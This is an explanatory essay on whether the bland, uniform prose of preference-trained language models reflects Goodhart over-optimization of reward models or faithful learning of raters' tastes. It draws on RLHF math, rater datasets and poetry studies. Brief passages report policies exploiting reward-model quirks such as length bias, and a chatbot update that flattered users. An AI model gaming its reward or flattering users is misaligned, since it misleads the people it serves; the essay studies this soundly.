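# Homogenized AI prose: Goodhart failure or faithful record of rater taste?

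## How does preference training shape a model's prose?

In the first and longest phase of its training, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a sermon or a recipe in roughly the style of the original, but it has no special tendency to do what a user asks, so developers train it further. Much of this later work is preference training, in which raters, who may be people or other AI models, compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones they picked.

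Models trained on raters' preferences tend to write fluent, familiar prose that varies little. One possible explanation is that training optimized too hard for a flawed proxy for good writing. The other is that training worked, and the model learned what most raters choose. In each explanation, the problem arises at a different point between a rater's choice and the finished model.

### One request, step by step

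Given the prompt "write the opening of a story about a funeral", a base model might well respond with another writing prompt, since lists of prompts are common on the web. Developers usually fix this first, through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that the company had to withdraw, describes this stage as training the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning on several reward signals follows. Fine-tuning can give a model a house style before raters compare any responses, which makes it harder to attribute a stylistic habit to the raters.

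The fine-tuned model now writes candidates. Here are two invented ones:

> A. The rain fell softly on the black umbrellas, as though the sky itself had come to say goodbye.
>
> B. My uncle had bought the second-cheapest coffin and was telling people so at the door.

Preference training usually uses only the rater's choice between two responses and discards the reason for it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters justify each choice in writing and tried training on the justifications. The resulting model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of how well such models tell better responses from worse, while a model trained on the choices alone scored 91.5.

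From many such choices the developer fits a reward model. This is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, written r(x, y): the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

> P(A chosen over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B on prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60 raters in 100 pick A, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, and the 40 who liked the coffin affect the result only by making that gap smaller.

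The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every funeral opening would not change its predictions. A high score therefore means that a response tends to beat others written for the same prompt, but it does not measure whether any of them is good.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, found that its reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose choices they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. But reward models also pick up surface features. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took a reward model trained on English data and tested it on pairs of answers in which one was known to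 be better. The model preferred the better answer in 84.6% of cases when both were concise, but in only 59.8% when the worse answer was longer. A second reward model, trained on the multilingual part of the same collection, lost only about six points on the same comparison, so the weakness depends heavily on the data. Testers can at least catch this kind of error in factual answers, but they have no answer key for the umbrellas and the coffin.

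In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, now called the policy, to score well:

> maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here π is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and over responses y that the policy writes to them. π_ref is the starting model, usually the fine-tuned one, which the developer keeps frozen for comparison. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it: for each response the policy writes, take the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), then average. The weight β sets the price of moving. If training has made opening A ten times likelier than it was at the start, A costs β times the logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β, each time the policy writes it. (Some papers write the weight as 1/β, so that a large β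 there means a weak penalty.)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this combination of a learned reward and a KL penalty, and InstructGPT made it well known. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of this reason, that the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and adds that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

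Their own contribution was a shortcut. The objective above has an exact solution:

> π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training takes everything the starting model might have written and reweights it by score. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to give the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x). Z(x) is the same for both funeral openings, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. The formula for the rater's choice then contains only the policy and its starting model, and the developer can fit the policy directly to the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model or fresh samples during training. The method still relies on Bradley–Terry and has the same optimum, so most of what follows about "the reward"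 applies to it as well.

### Who does the choosing

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model with those contractors and the researchers instructing them, not with any broader notion of human values. Paid raters are still used. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, reproduces a passage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 about workers the company engages through data platforms for "preference selection" and other tasks.

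Open datasets give the best view of such work. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 both use human raters, and for HelpSteer3 more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged about 40,000 pairs. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Writing had no comparable category. An English request for a story would fall into the general subset, which had lower requirements for raters, even though Wang, Zeng and colleagues cite an engaging story as an example of output whose quality nobody can verify.

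How these datasets handle disagreement between raters matters a good deal for prose. Each HelpSteer2 rater marks a pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is), with no option for a tie. The raw marks agree only moderately, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then keep the three most similar marks for each pair, discard the pair if even those three lie more than two points apart, and leave out pairs that average to about zero. Agreement rises to 0.878. This filtering is sensible for a question with a right answer, but it can hide disagreement over something like the funeral openings. If three raters mark A "better" and two mark B "better", the rule keeps only the three marks for A, and the dataset records a clear preference for A. If four raters split evenly, the rule discards the pair.

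Users also act as raters when they click on reactions to a chatbot's messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which messages would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users left on roughly one message in a thousand. They used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, and compared three policies whose training differed only in the weight on Love. The heaviest weight raised Love reactions by 28% in a live test. When the researchers read samples of the outputs, the most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. They had no formal measure of style, but because the rest of the training was held fixed, this is decent evidence that a change of rater can change the prose. OpenAI's withdrawn update had also added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI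 thinks helped make the model flatter users. Several other changes went in at the same time, so the effect of the clicks is harder to isolate in that case.

AI judges are the third kind of rater, and the cheapest. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected about 256,000 responses to 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 score each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The Tülu 3 mixture (*Tulu 3*, 2024) adapts this method with GPT-4o as judge. It averages each response's four scores, takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and draws the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. This produced about 271,000 pairs for the smaller of two models, trained with a direct method that also corrects for length. None of the four criteria names style or originality, so the coffin can score well only for qualities such as helpfulness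 and honesty. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favor its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly, and a judge with that bias would reward prose like its own.

### Two things "homogenized" can mean

Homogenized prose can mean a narrow, familiar style, which a reader can spot in a single passage such as "Grief, she realized, was not an ending but a quieter kind of beginning." It can also mean sameness across outputs, which shows only in a set. For example, eight out of ten funeral openings might have a daughter named Sarah standing in the rain with an unopened letter in her coat.

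Uniform style and uniform content can occur separately. A model could write ten openings about different funerals, including a burial at sea, a state funeral and a pet's burial, all in the same hushed cadence. Another could write ten stylistically distinctive openings that are all about a hearse driver who gets lost.

An example of the first kind outside fiction is the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that its rate rose from 0.13 per thousand words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, and that two recent GPT models used it in every paper they wrote for the study. It is harder to tell where in training such a habit enters. When Zamaraeva and colleagues compared successive training stages of a small Tülu 3 model, the phrase was no more common at the end than after supervised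 fine-tuning. They suspect the habit comes from the preference data and objectives of the commercial models, which outsiders cannot inspect.

The causes can differ because the reward model scores one response at a time. If raters reliably prefer the umbrellas to the coffin, that preference goes into r(x, y), and the policy moves toward umbrellas. What raters like, or what the reward model mistakes for it, can narrow the style in this way. But a rater who compares two openings never sees the other eight, and no term in the reward compares a response with others to the same prompt. Sameness can come from the strength of the optimization. Suppose 60 of 100 raters chose A, as before, and the starting model was equally likely to write either opening. By the exact solution above, with β at 1, the trained policy writes A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become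 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and B all but disappears. The reward model made no mistake in either case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability. Sameness can also start earlier, in fine-tuning on a narrow set of ideal responses, or in a base model that already tended to write the funeral one way.

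One of two rival explanations of homogenized prose is a Goodhart failure, named after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. On this view, raters' choices and the scores fitted to them were a rough proxy for good writing. Mild training on the proxy improved the prose, but harder training raised the score while the writing stayed the same or got worse.

The second explanation is that the model accurately reflects raters' taste. Most raters, given a few minutes to compare two openings, choose the one with the rain and the umbrellas. The reward model learned that preference correctly, and the policy writes to match it. In that case, a more accurate reward model would only produce more openings of that kind. Getting openings like the one about the uncle and his coffin would require asking different raters or asking them a different question.

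## What would count as a Goodhart failure, and what as faithful learning?

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained a model on people's choices between summaries, and it learned mostly to copy sentences from the source text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the labelers thought these summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whose judgment the model was meant to learn, and no further measurement of the model could settle that.

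Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This approach works when the people in charge know what they want from a summary. It is much less clear whose judgment raters should learn to imitate when they evaluate a funeral scene.

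### Three targets

"Good writing" could mean at least three things here. The narrowest is what raters chose under the conditions of the task, including the instructions, the pay and the side-by-side comparison of two responses. In *Lecture 8* of a course on preference training, Nathan Lambert asks students to make such a choice between two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most people could do it in half a minute. A policy is faithful to this target if raters from the same pool keep choosing its output under the same conditions.

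A second target is what the same raters would prefer after reflection and a lot of reading. A rater who picked the poem about a goldfish that swims in circles and dreams might want something else by the thirtieth poem about a small creature finding wonder in a small place. Existing data can rarely show this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice.

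The third is quality judged by a standard independent of the raters, such as an editor's decision to publish or a critic's argument. Many complaints about AI prose assume such a standard, but anyone who appeals to one has to defend it, since editors and critics disagree too.

If raters pick the opening with the rain and the umbrellas but later tire of it, and no editor would have printed it, then it is faithful to the first target and a failure by the other two. So two people may agree on every fact even though one calls homogenized prose a Goodhart failure and the other calls it an accurate record of taste. Their dispute is factual only if they mean the same target. From here on, "over-optimization" means a Goodhart failure against the first target, the only one of the three that the training data sample directly.

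### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such a collapse: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind needs nothing more than an imprecise measure. Suppose a reward model's score for a funeral opening is its true appeal to raters plus some random error. A developer who generates a thousand openings and keeps the top scorer gets one that is probably good and probably also lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the disappointment. If appeal and error are independent, both follow a bell curve and both average zero, then

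> expected appeal = score × Var(appeal) / ( Var(appeal) + Var(error) )

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, an opening that scores 4 has an expected appeal of 2. That is half of what the score promised, but it is still better than an opening that scores 3. On these assumptions, harder selection always gives some improvement.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are common enough, optimizing the proxy can damage the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm.

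*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an early version of the four-part scheme, objects that any definition of "Goodhart" that includes the regressional kind is very broad. The objection applies here because no reward model is perfect. Every model trained on preferences therefore has a regressional gap between score and appeal, so that gap does not explain the umbrellas. A Goodhart failure requires the target to stop improving or get worse.

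In extremal failure, optimization pushes the outputs into a region where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. Suppose the rated openings contained between zero and two similes each, and raters tended to prefer the ones with two. The reward model learns to score similes highly. The policy then writes openings with nine, and the score keeps rising after people have begun to dislike them. Gao and colleagues give answer length as their example and think this mechanism explains most of the decline they measured.

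But homogenized prose is not a neat example of extremal failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, locates the danger in outputs that are far from typical, while the usual complaint about AI prose is that it is too typical. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, mentions models that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model favors them, which is what one expects when a policy moves far from typical text. The umbrellas count as an extremal failure only if their concentration is what makes them atypical, since each simile is ordinary but nine in one paragraph are unusual.

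Causal failure occurs when a policy acts on something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Writers who have watched people closely at funerals tend to include odd details, such as the uncle's remark about the coffin. Close observation produces both these details and good openings, so the two go together in the rated data. A policy can add the smell of lilies to every paragraph without that observation. Gao and colleagues expect causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their measurements, so we probably couldn't distinguish the two from a graph of scores.

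In adversarial failure, another agent with its own goals games the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this but warned that later ones might not be. People can already do it. For example, a rater paid by the item might save time by pasting each pair of openings into a chatbot, and the developer would then record the chatbot's taste as the rater's. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases as "cobra effects", after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes.

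### Four places to lose the signal

These mechanisms explain how a proxy breaks, but it also helps to ask where, since a rater's taste passes through several stages before it reaches the finished model.

The first loss can occur when a rater's taste is recorded as a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They think the first person had no real opinion to report, while the second probably had one but formed it on the spot, since the answer can look balanced or evasive depending on what comes to the rater's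 mind.

Choosing between funeral openings is probably more like the second case, since the same reader can find the umbrellas moving or overdone, but this is a guess. The figures come from scores for single responses, many on touchy subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete outputs can be easier, and that a rater who picks A three times in four has a weak preference that training can reasonably use. The choice becomes a problem when it depends on something irrelevant, such as which response appeared first.

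Raters may not catch such errors themselves. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when their recorded preferences had been swapped, and reward models learned from the unstable labels with no visible change in the standard metrics.

None of this counts against the first target, which consists of the recorded choices, accidents included. It counts against the second.

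The next loss is between the sampled raters and all readers. InstructGPT's panel was small, and HelpSteer2's filtering discards some of the disagreement within its own panel. Collecting more labels averages out noise, but the result is still the preference of the sampled raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the assumption that makes this look harmless, which is that for any two responses there is one fixed probability that people prefer the first, and that disagreement is noise around it. If readers really do differ, no single probability describes them all.

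Losses between the choices and the reward model are easier to measure. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked how often the edited version won. When the edit also made the summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The model therefore favored length more than the people did. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, tried to predict which response a person would pick from everything it could measure about the conversation, including length, structure, hedging and quality scores from an AI judge. Accuracy leveled off at about 66%. This could mean that people respond to qualities that nobody has measured, or that their picks are partly random, which would be a loss at the earlier step.

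The last loss is between the reward model and the policy. A reward model can be right about nearly everything people have written and still be wrong about the text the policy moves toward, so where its errors fall matters as well as how many it makes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges for creative writing and used them to train story-writing policies. One judge agreed with their reference 79.2% of the time on existing stories. A later version of that judge agreed 82.3% of the time but trained a worse policy, as rated by the same reference.

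Over-optimization requires a loss at one of the last two steps. Learning can be faithful even with heavy losses at the first two, in which case the model accurately reproduces choices that were a poor record of taste, or a good record of a few people's taste. Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their experiments cover the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which they list as a separate problem. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

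### A test that separates the explanations

The decisive experiment keeps the reward model fixed and varies how hard the policy optimizes against it. The developer trains several policies from one starting model, each with a smaller KL penalty than the last, and has them write openings for the same new prompts. New raters from the original pool then compare each policy's openings with a fixed set from the starting model. The raters need the same instructions, pay and time as the original raters, and they should not know which model wrote each opening.

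Suppose a lightly trained policy wins 70% of its comparisons against a fixed set, and a heavily trained one scores 2 points of reward above that set, which implies an 88% win rate under Bradley–Terry. If the heavily trained policy wins 88%, the model has learned the raters' choices faithfully. If it wins 76%, the reward overstates the gain, as regressional error would predict, but raters still prefer the result to the lightly trained policy's. If it wins 55%, the extra training has made the policy worse by the raters' own judgment.

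Stiennon and colleagues ran a version of this with human labelers and short summaries. Approval rose under light optimization, then fell as optimization increased. The result may not carry over to fiction, because a funeral scene, unlike a summary, has no source text to be faithful to.

Because human judgments are expensive, most later work replaces the fresh raters with a second, usually larger model, whose scores serve as the "gold" standard. Gao and colleagues did this, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in a gold score on medical and scientific questions. This is a reasonable way to study the mechanism, but the substitute model can have flaws of its own. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on Reddit votes on human-written stories. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes, but they say this does not establish that it agrees with people about text written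 by a policy. The gold judge usually rated policies whose judges gave a verdict directly above policies whose judges reasoned first. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of those outputs, it preferred the direct-verdict policy's output in 42, which is close to chance.

Other observations can also help to separate the explanations, though less cleanly:

| Observation | If the model learned raters' choices faithfully | If training over-optimized |
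|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters from the original pool judge increasingly optimized outputs | Approval rises, then holds | Approval rises, then falls while the reward keeps rising |
| The same raters compare familiar and distinctive passages by human writers | They choose the familiar ones about as often as the reward model predicts | They choose the familiar ones less often than the reward model predicts |
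| The developer fits a more accurate reward model to the same raters | The prose stays familiar, or becomes more so | The worst habits fade |
| The developer strengthens the KL penalty | The style weakens and approval drops | The style weakens and approval recovers |
| The developer recruits raters with different tastes | The style changes to match them | Habits that come from the reward model's errors persist |
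| Many outputs for one prompt resemble each other | Possible | Possible |

Readers often notice sameness across outputs first, but it doesn't show whether a model's prose is a Goodhart failure or faithful learning. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the outputs from the most highly rated stage of training shared an opening line. Their gold judge compares stories two at a time, so it had no way to penalize the repetition.

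The experiment also provides no evidence about the second and third targets, because a policy could win 88% of its comparisons and still bore the same raters within a week.

### Lambert's structural account

Lambert, who trains language models for a living, thinks bad AI prose results from how developers train models and whom they sell them to. His essay *Why AI writing is mid*, in his newsletter Interconnects, lists several causes, and they do not all support the same explanation.

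His point about averages is a faithful-learning argument. Developers tune a model for "the average user", and because many users disagree about what good writing is, the tuning removes the quirks. This can happen even if the reward model is right.

Lambert argues that pay can make raters' recorded choices differ from their taste. Good writing takes longer to read, and developers often pay per item, so raters have a small financial reason to prefer text they can read quickly. If Lambert is right, the prose is faithful to raters' recorded choices but a Goodhart failure when judged by their taste. Paying half of the raters by the hour would be an easy way to check this, but he offers no measurement. He also blames a bias toward length, which seems slightly at odds with raters being in a hurry, unless they are skimming.

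Competition between training goals is a third explanation, distinct from both Goodhart failure and faithful learning. Preference training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and more, and style gets little of the optimization because it is hard to measure. The remedy is nearly the opposite of the one for a Goodhart failure. If developers have barely optimized style, they should push harder on a reward that measures it, whereas an over-optimized model should be optimized less. Lambert adds that no developer will give up performance in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, though this explains why nobody fixes the problem more than how it arose.

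Only length bias and sycophancy look like over-optimization in his account. He describes them as signals that training exploits although nobody set them as goals, but even these could be what raters really chose. Most of his account would therefore hold whatever the result of the decisive test. It is best read as an argument that raters' choices under working conditions are a poor target for prose.

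### Branwen's missing column

The essayist Gwern Branwen's *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* (2024) argues that research on "preference learning" predicts mass popularity rather than learning anyone's preferences, and dismisses disagreement as noise. Branwen cites the Direct Preference Optimization paper, which found that people disagreed up to 35% of the time about simple summaries and used this to justify AI judges. He sees the disagreement as a reason to doubt that there is one human preference to model.

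In a 2024 comment under *ideas for benchmarking llm creativity*, Branwen reports asking the developer of a new image generator how much of the variation in its ratings came from differences between raters. The developer didn't know, and neither did a senior person at a language-model company the following night. Branwen suspects that many datasets discard the record of which rater made which choice. Two conversations are thin evidence for how common this is, but the argument about what would be lost is sound. If 60 choices in 100 favor umbrellas over the coffin, every rater may pick umbrellas 60% of the time, or 60 raters may always want umbrellas and 40 always want the coffin. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices would be the same in both cases, yet in the second a developer could please everybody by writing two kinds of opening. To distinguish the cases, the developer would need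 a dataset that identifies the rater behind each choice and includes several choices from each person.

Branwen appears to accept both explanations. He says that ordinary people asked to rate poems prefer the output of tuned models, which is faithful learning. He also says that heavy selection on an average score makes "the tails come apart", a phrase Manheim and Garrabrant use as another name for regressional Goodhart, and that "a suit cut to fit all may wind up fitting none". The two explanations are compatible if his target is each reader's own taste and the average is the proxy. In that case, a model can match the raters' average taste perfectly and still fail most of them.

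A different panel of raters would still yield a single average, but it would be a different average, so Branwen goes too far when he says that changing the panel changes nothing. He was replying to a commenter who had proposed hiring editors and literary scouts as raters, and he argued that any panel yields another lowest common denominator. But when Meta gave more weight to users' "Love" reactions, the prose became bubblier, and a panel of editors might well push it toward the uncle and his coffin. That would help readers who only want fewer umbrellas, but not those who want something of their own.

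Rater identities would also be less useful than Branwen hopes if people are as inconsistent as the PRISM scores suggest, because we could not separate a person's taste from chance using only a handful of their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues propose having raters judge a small subset of the items twice, which would help with this and add little work.

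## Do ordinary raters prefer fluent, familiar prose?

The faithful-learning explanation depends on the claim that most raters choose the umbrella opening over the coffin opening because it is familiar and easy to read. Researchers can test this claim without training a model. Experiments on chatbot answers, poems and scientific abstracts mostly find a preference for familiar, easy-to-read writing. The preference is often small, and it is hard to show that people are responding to familiarity itself rather than something that comes with it, such as clarity.

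### Why easy reading might feel like good writing

People tend to like something more after encountering it a few times, even if they have learned nothing new about it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, after a 1968 paper by Robert Zajonc. In some of his experiments, people saw invented words or Chinese-style characters up to 25 times each, then guessed whether each had a good or a bad meaning. They guessed better meanings for the ones they had seen more often.

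A related idea is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman argued in a 2004 review that people feel this ease as pleasure and credit that pleasure to the object. Their evidence included experiments in which people liked simple shapes more when a stronger contrast with the background made them easier to see.

These results may not carry over to prose, because there is little to like about a shape on a screen beyond how easy it is to see. A rater also has never read the umbrellas opening and is familiar only with its elements: rain at a funeral, a grieving sky, and a sentence that ends about where the reader expects.

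AI text seems easy to read. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and found the model's text easier to read in about 70% of cases. They also tended to assume a person had written the easier one.

But readers also value things other than ease. *Parallelisms and deviations*, a study of poetic language, compared ratings of poems, proverbs and humorous couplets. The poems scored highest on aesthetic qualities and lowest on how easy they were to understand, a result the study describes as hard to reconcile with the standard fluency account. The study suggests that working through a difficulty can bring a larger reward. The three genres differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, a rater with half a minute per pair might notice that a passage is difficult but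 not have time to get the reward.

### An estimate from helpfulness ratings

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these tendencies carry over into preference data, and they call the result typicality bias. They write the reward as

> r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

The term r_true measures how well response y fulfills prompt x. Here π_ref is a base model, not the fine-tuned starting model of the earlier formulas. The probability it assigns to a passage roughly measures how typical the passage is. The weight α is the strength of the bias. If α is positive, raters favor the more typical of two equally useful responses. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, as Z(x) did earlier.

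To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, the forerunner of HelpSteer2, in which people rated individual responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then tested whether the response rated more helpful tended to have a higher average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

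These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is modest. In the matched pairs, a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival gets the higher mark about 59% of the time (odds of a little over 1.4 to 1).

The equation uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the estimate uses the average per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is the same as a weight of about 0.003 on the total. The 0.57 therefore can't go straight into the formula for how typicality bias sharpens the policy, which also uses the total. Averaging is still sensible in the regression, because otherwise almost any long response would count as untypical.

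In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets. Across five base models, the chosen response was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer estimate because the pairs can differ in correctness, and the chosen responses may be more probable partly because they are right. GPT-4 judged the pairs in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so that result isn't direct evidence of human taste. Humans rated HelpSteer2 and the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, but none of the datasets is a collection of fiction or poetry.

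### What does α measure?

Zhang and colleagues read α as a bias that pulls raters away from true quality. The same numbers would appear if raters simply enjoyed typical writing. To see why, take any number k and move that much typicality into the utility term:

> r_true + α · log π_ref = ( r_true + k · log π_ref ) + ( α − k ) · log π_ref

The two sides are the same reward, so they predict the same choices. If k equals α, the bias disappears and a liking for typical text becomes part of what makes a response good. Choices alone can't show which description is right, so r_true has to be measured separately. Zhang and colleagues used correctness, which is reasonable for a question about tax law. But correctness hardly applies to a funeral opening, so it misses everything that makes one opening better than another.

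A third possibility is that raters don't care about typicality at all. Two equally correct answers can still differ in grammar, order and clarity, and a base model assigns low probability to garbled sentences. Suppose raters care only about clarity, each extra unit of average log-probability goes with half a point of clarity, and each point of clarity adds 1.14 points of reward. The regression would then give an α of 0.57.

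The third possibility, that raters only want clarity, matters more for explaining homogenized prose than the choice between bias and taste. If raters have either a bias or a taste for the typical, they choose the umbrellas, and a model that learns to do the same has learned their choices faithfully. Whether the result is a mistake depends on which target one has in mind. But if raters only want clarity, they should not penalize the opening about the uncle and his coffin, which is unusual but perfectly clear. A model that avoids such openings would then have learned a preference that did not come from its raters.

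Better-controlled comparisons could separate these readings. HelpSteer also includes coherence ratings, so researchers could match the pairs on coherence too and see how far α falls. A stronger test would use pairs that differ in a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built such pairs for several stylistic habits, collected human preferences between them, and compared these with reward models' preferences. Researchers could use the same method to compare two versions of a funeral scene, equally clear and with the same events, one written in stock phrases and the other in fresh ones.

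Bias and taste produce the same choices, so telling them apart would take a different kind of experiment. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an old finding that a good mood makes people more satisfied with their lives in general, unless someone points out what caused the mood. Similarly, a researcher could tell half the raters that a passage may read easily because they have read so many like it. Raters who then changed their minds would be treating the ease as a bias, while those who still chose the umbrellas would be standing by their taste. Chen and colleagues propose a similar test of how people decide whether a person made a work, but caution that such a reminder might change how people read.

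*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, says that the influence of answer style is "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference" when prompts are open-ended.

### Poems by ChatGPT and by poets

The best-known evidence that the public likes machine-made writing comes from two experiments that Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in 2024, using ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes how Porter and Machery took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT for short poems in each poet's style. They kept the first five it produced for each poet, whatever the quality.

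In the first experiment, according to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In the second, 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty and originality, using seven-point scales. Chen and colleagues, who reanalyzed the data, report an average of 5.30 for the AI poems and 4.18 for the human ones. That gap is much larger than any in the HelpSteer data.

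Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were more straightforward. In the first experiment, people explaining their guesses used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. On this view, readers mistook the difficulty of human poems for incoherence, but grasped a mood or theme in the AI poems at once. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less. The explanation is plausible, but the comments and ratings come from different experiments with different people, so nobody knows whether the readers who were confused also gave low marks.

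Davis accepts this account of the ratings but disputes almost everything else. He finds hardly an original thought or phrase in the fifty AI poems, one of which is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. He also shows that they are so alike in form that a rule can identify them. Attributing to ChatGPT any Shakespearean sonnet, any single couplet and any poem in four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB is right about 88% of the time. So the AI poems were easy to tell apart from the others, but the participants didn't know what to look for.

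Davis's objection to the choice of poets matters more here. The human poems in the second experiment were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and the AI poems imitated five other poets. He says that none of the ten, except perhaps Chaucer, wrote especially for a mass audience, and most of the Chaucer in the full collection was in Middle English. He suspects that Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better. If so, the experiment shows that people who seldom read poetry prefer easy verse to hard verse, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

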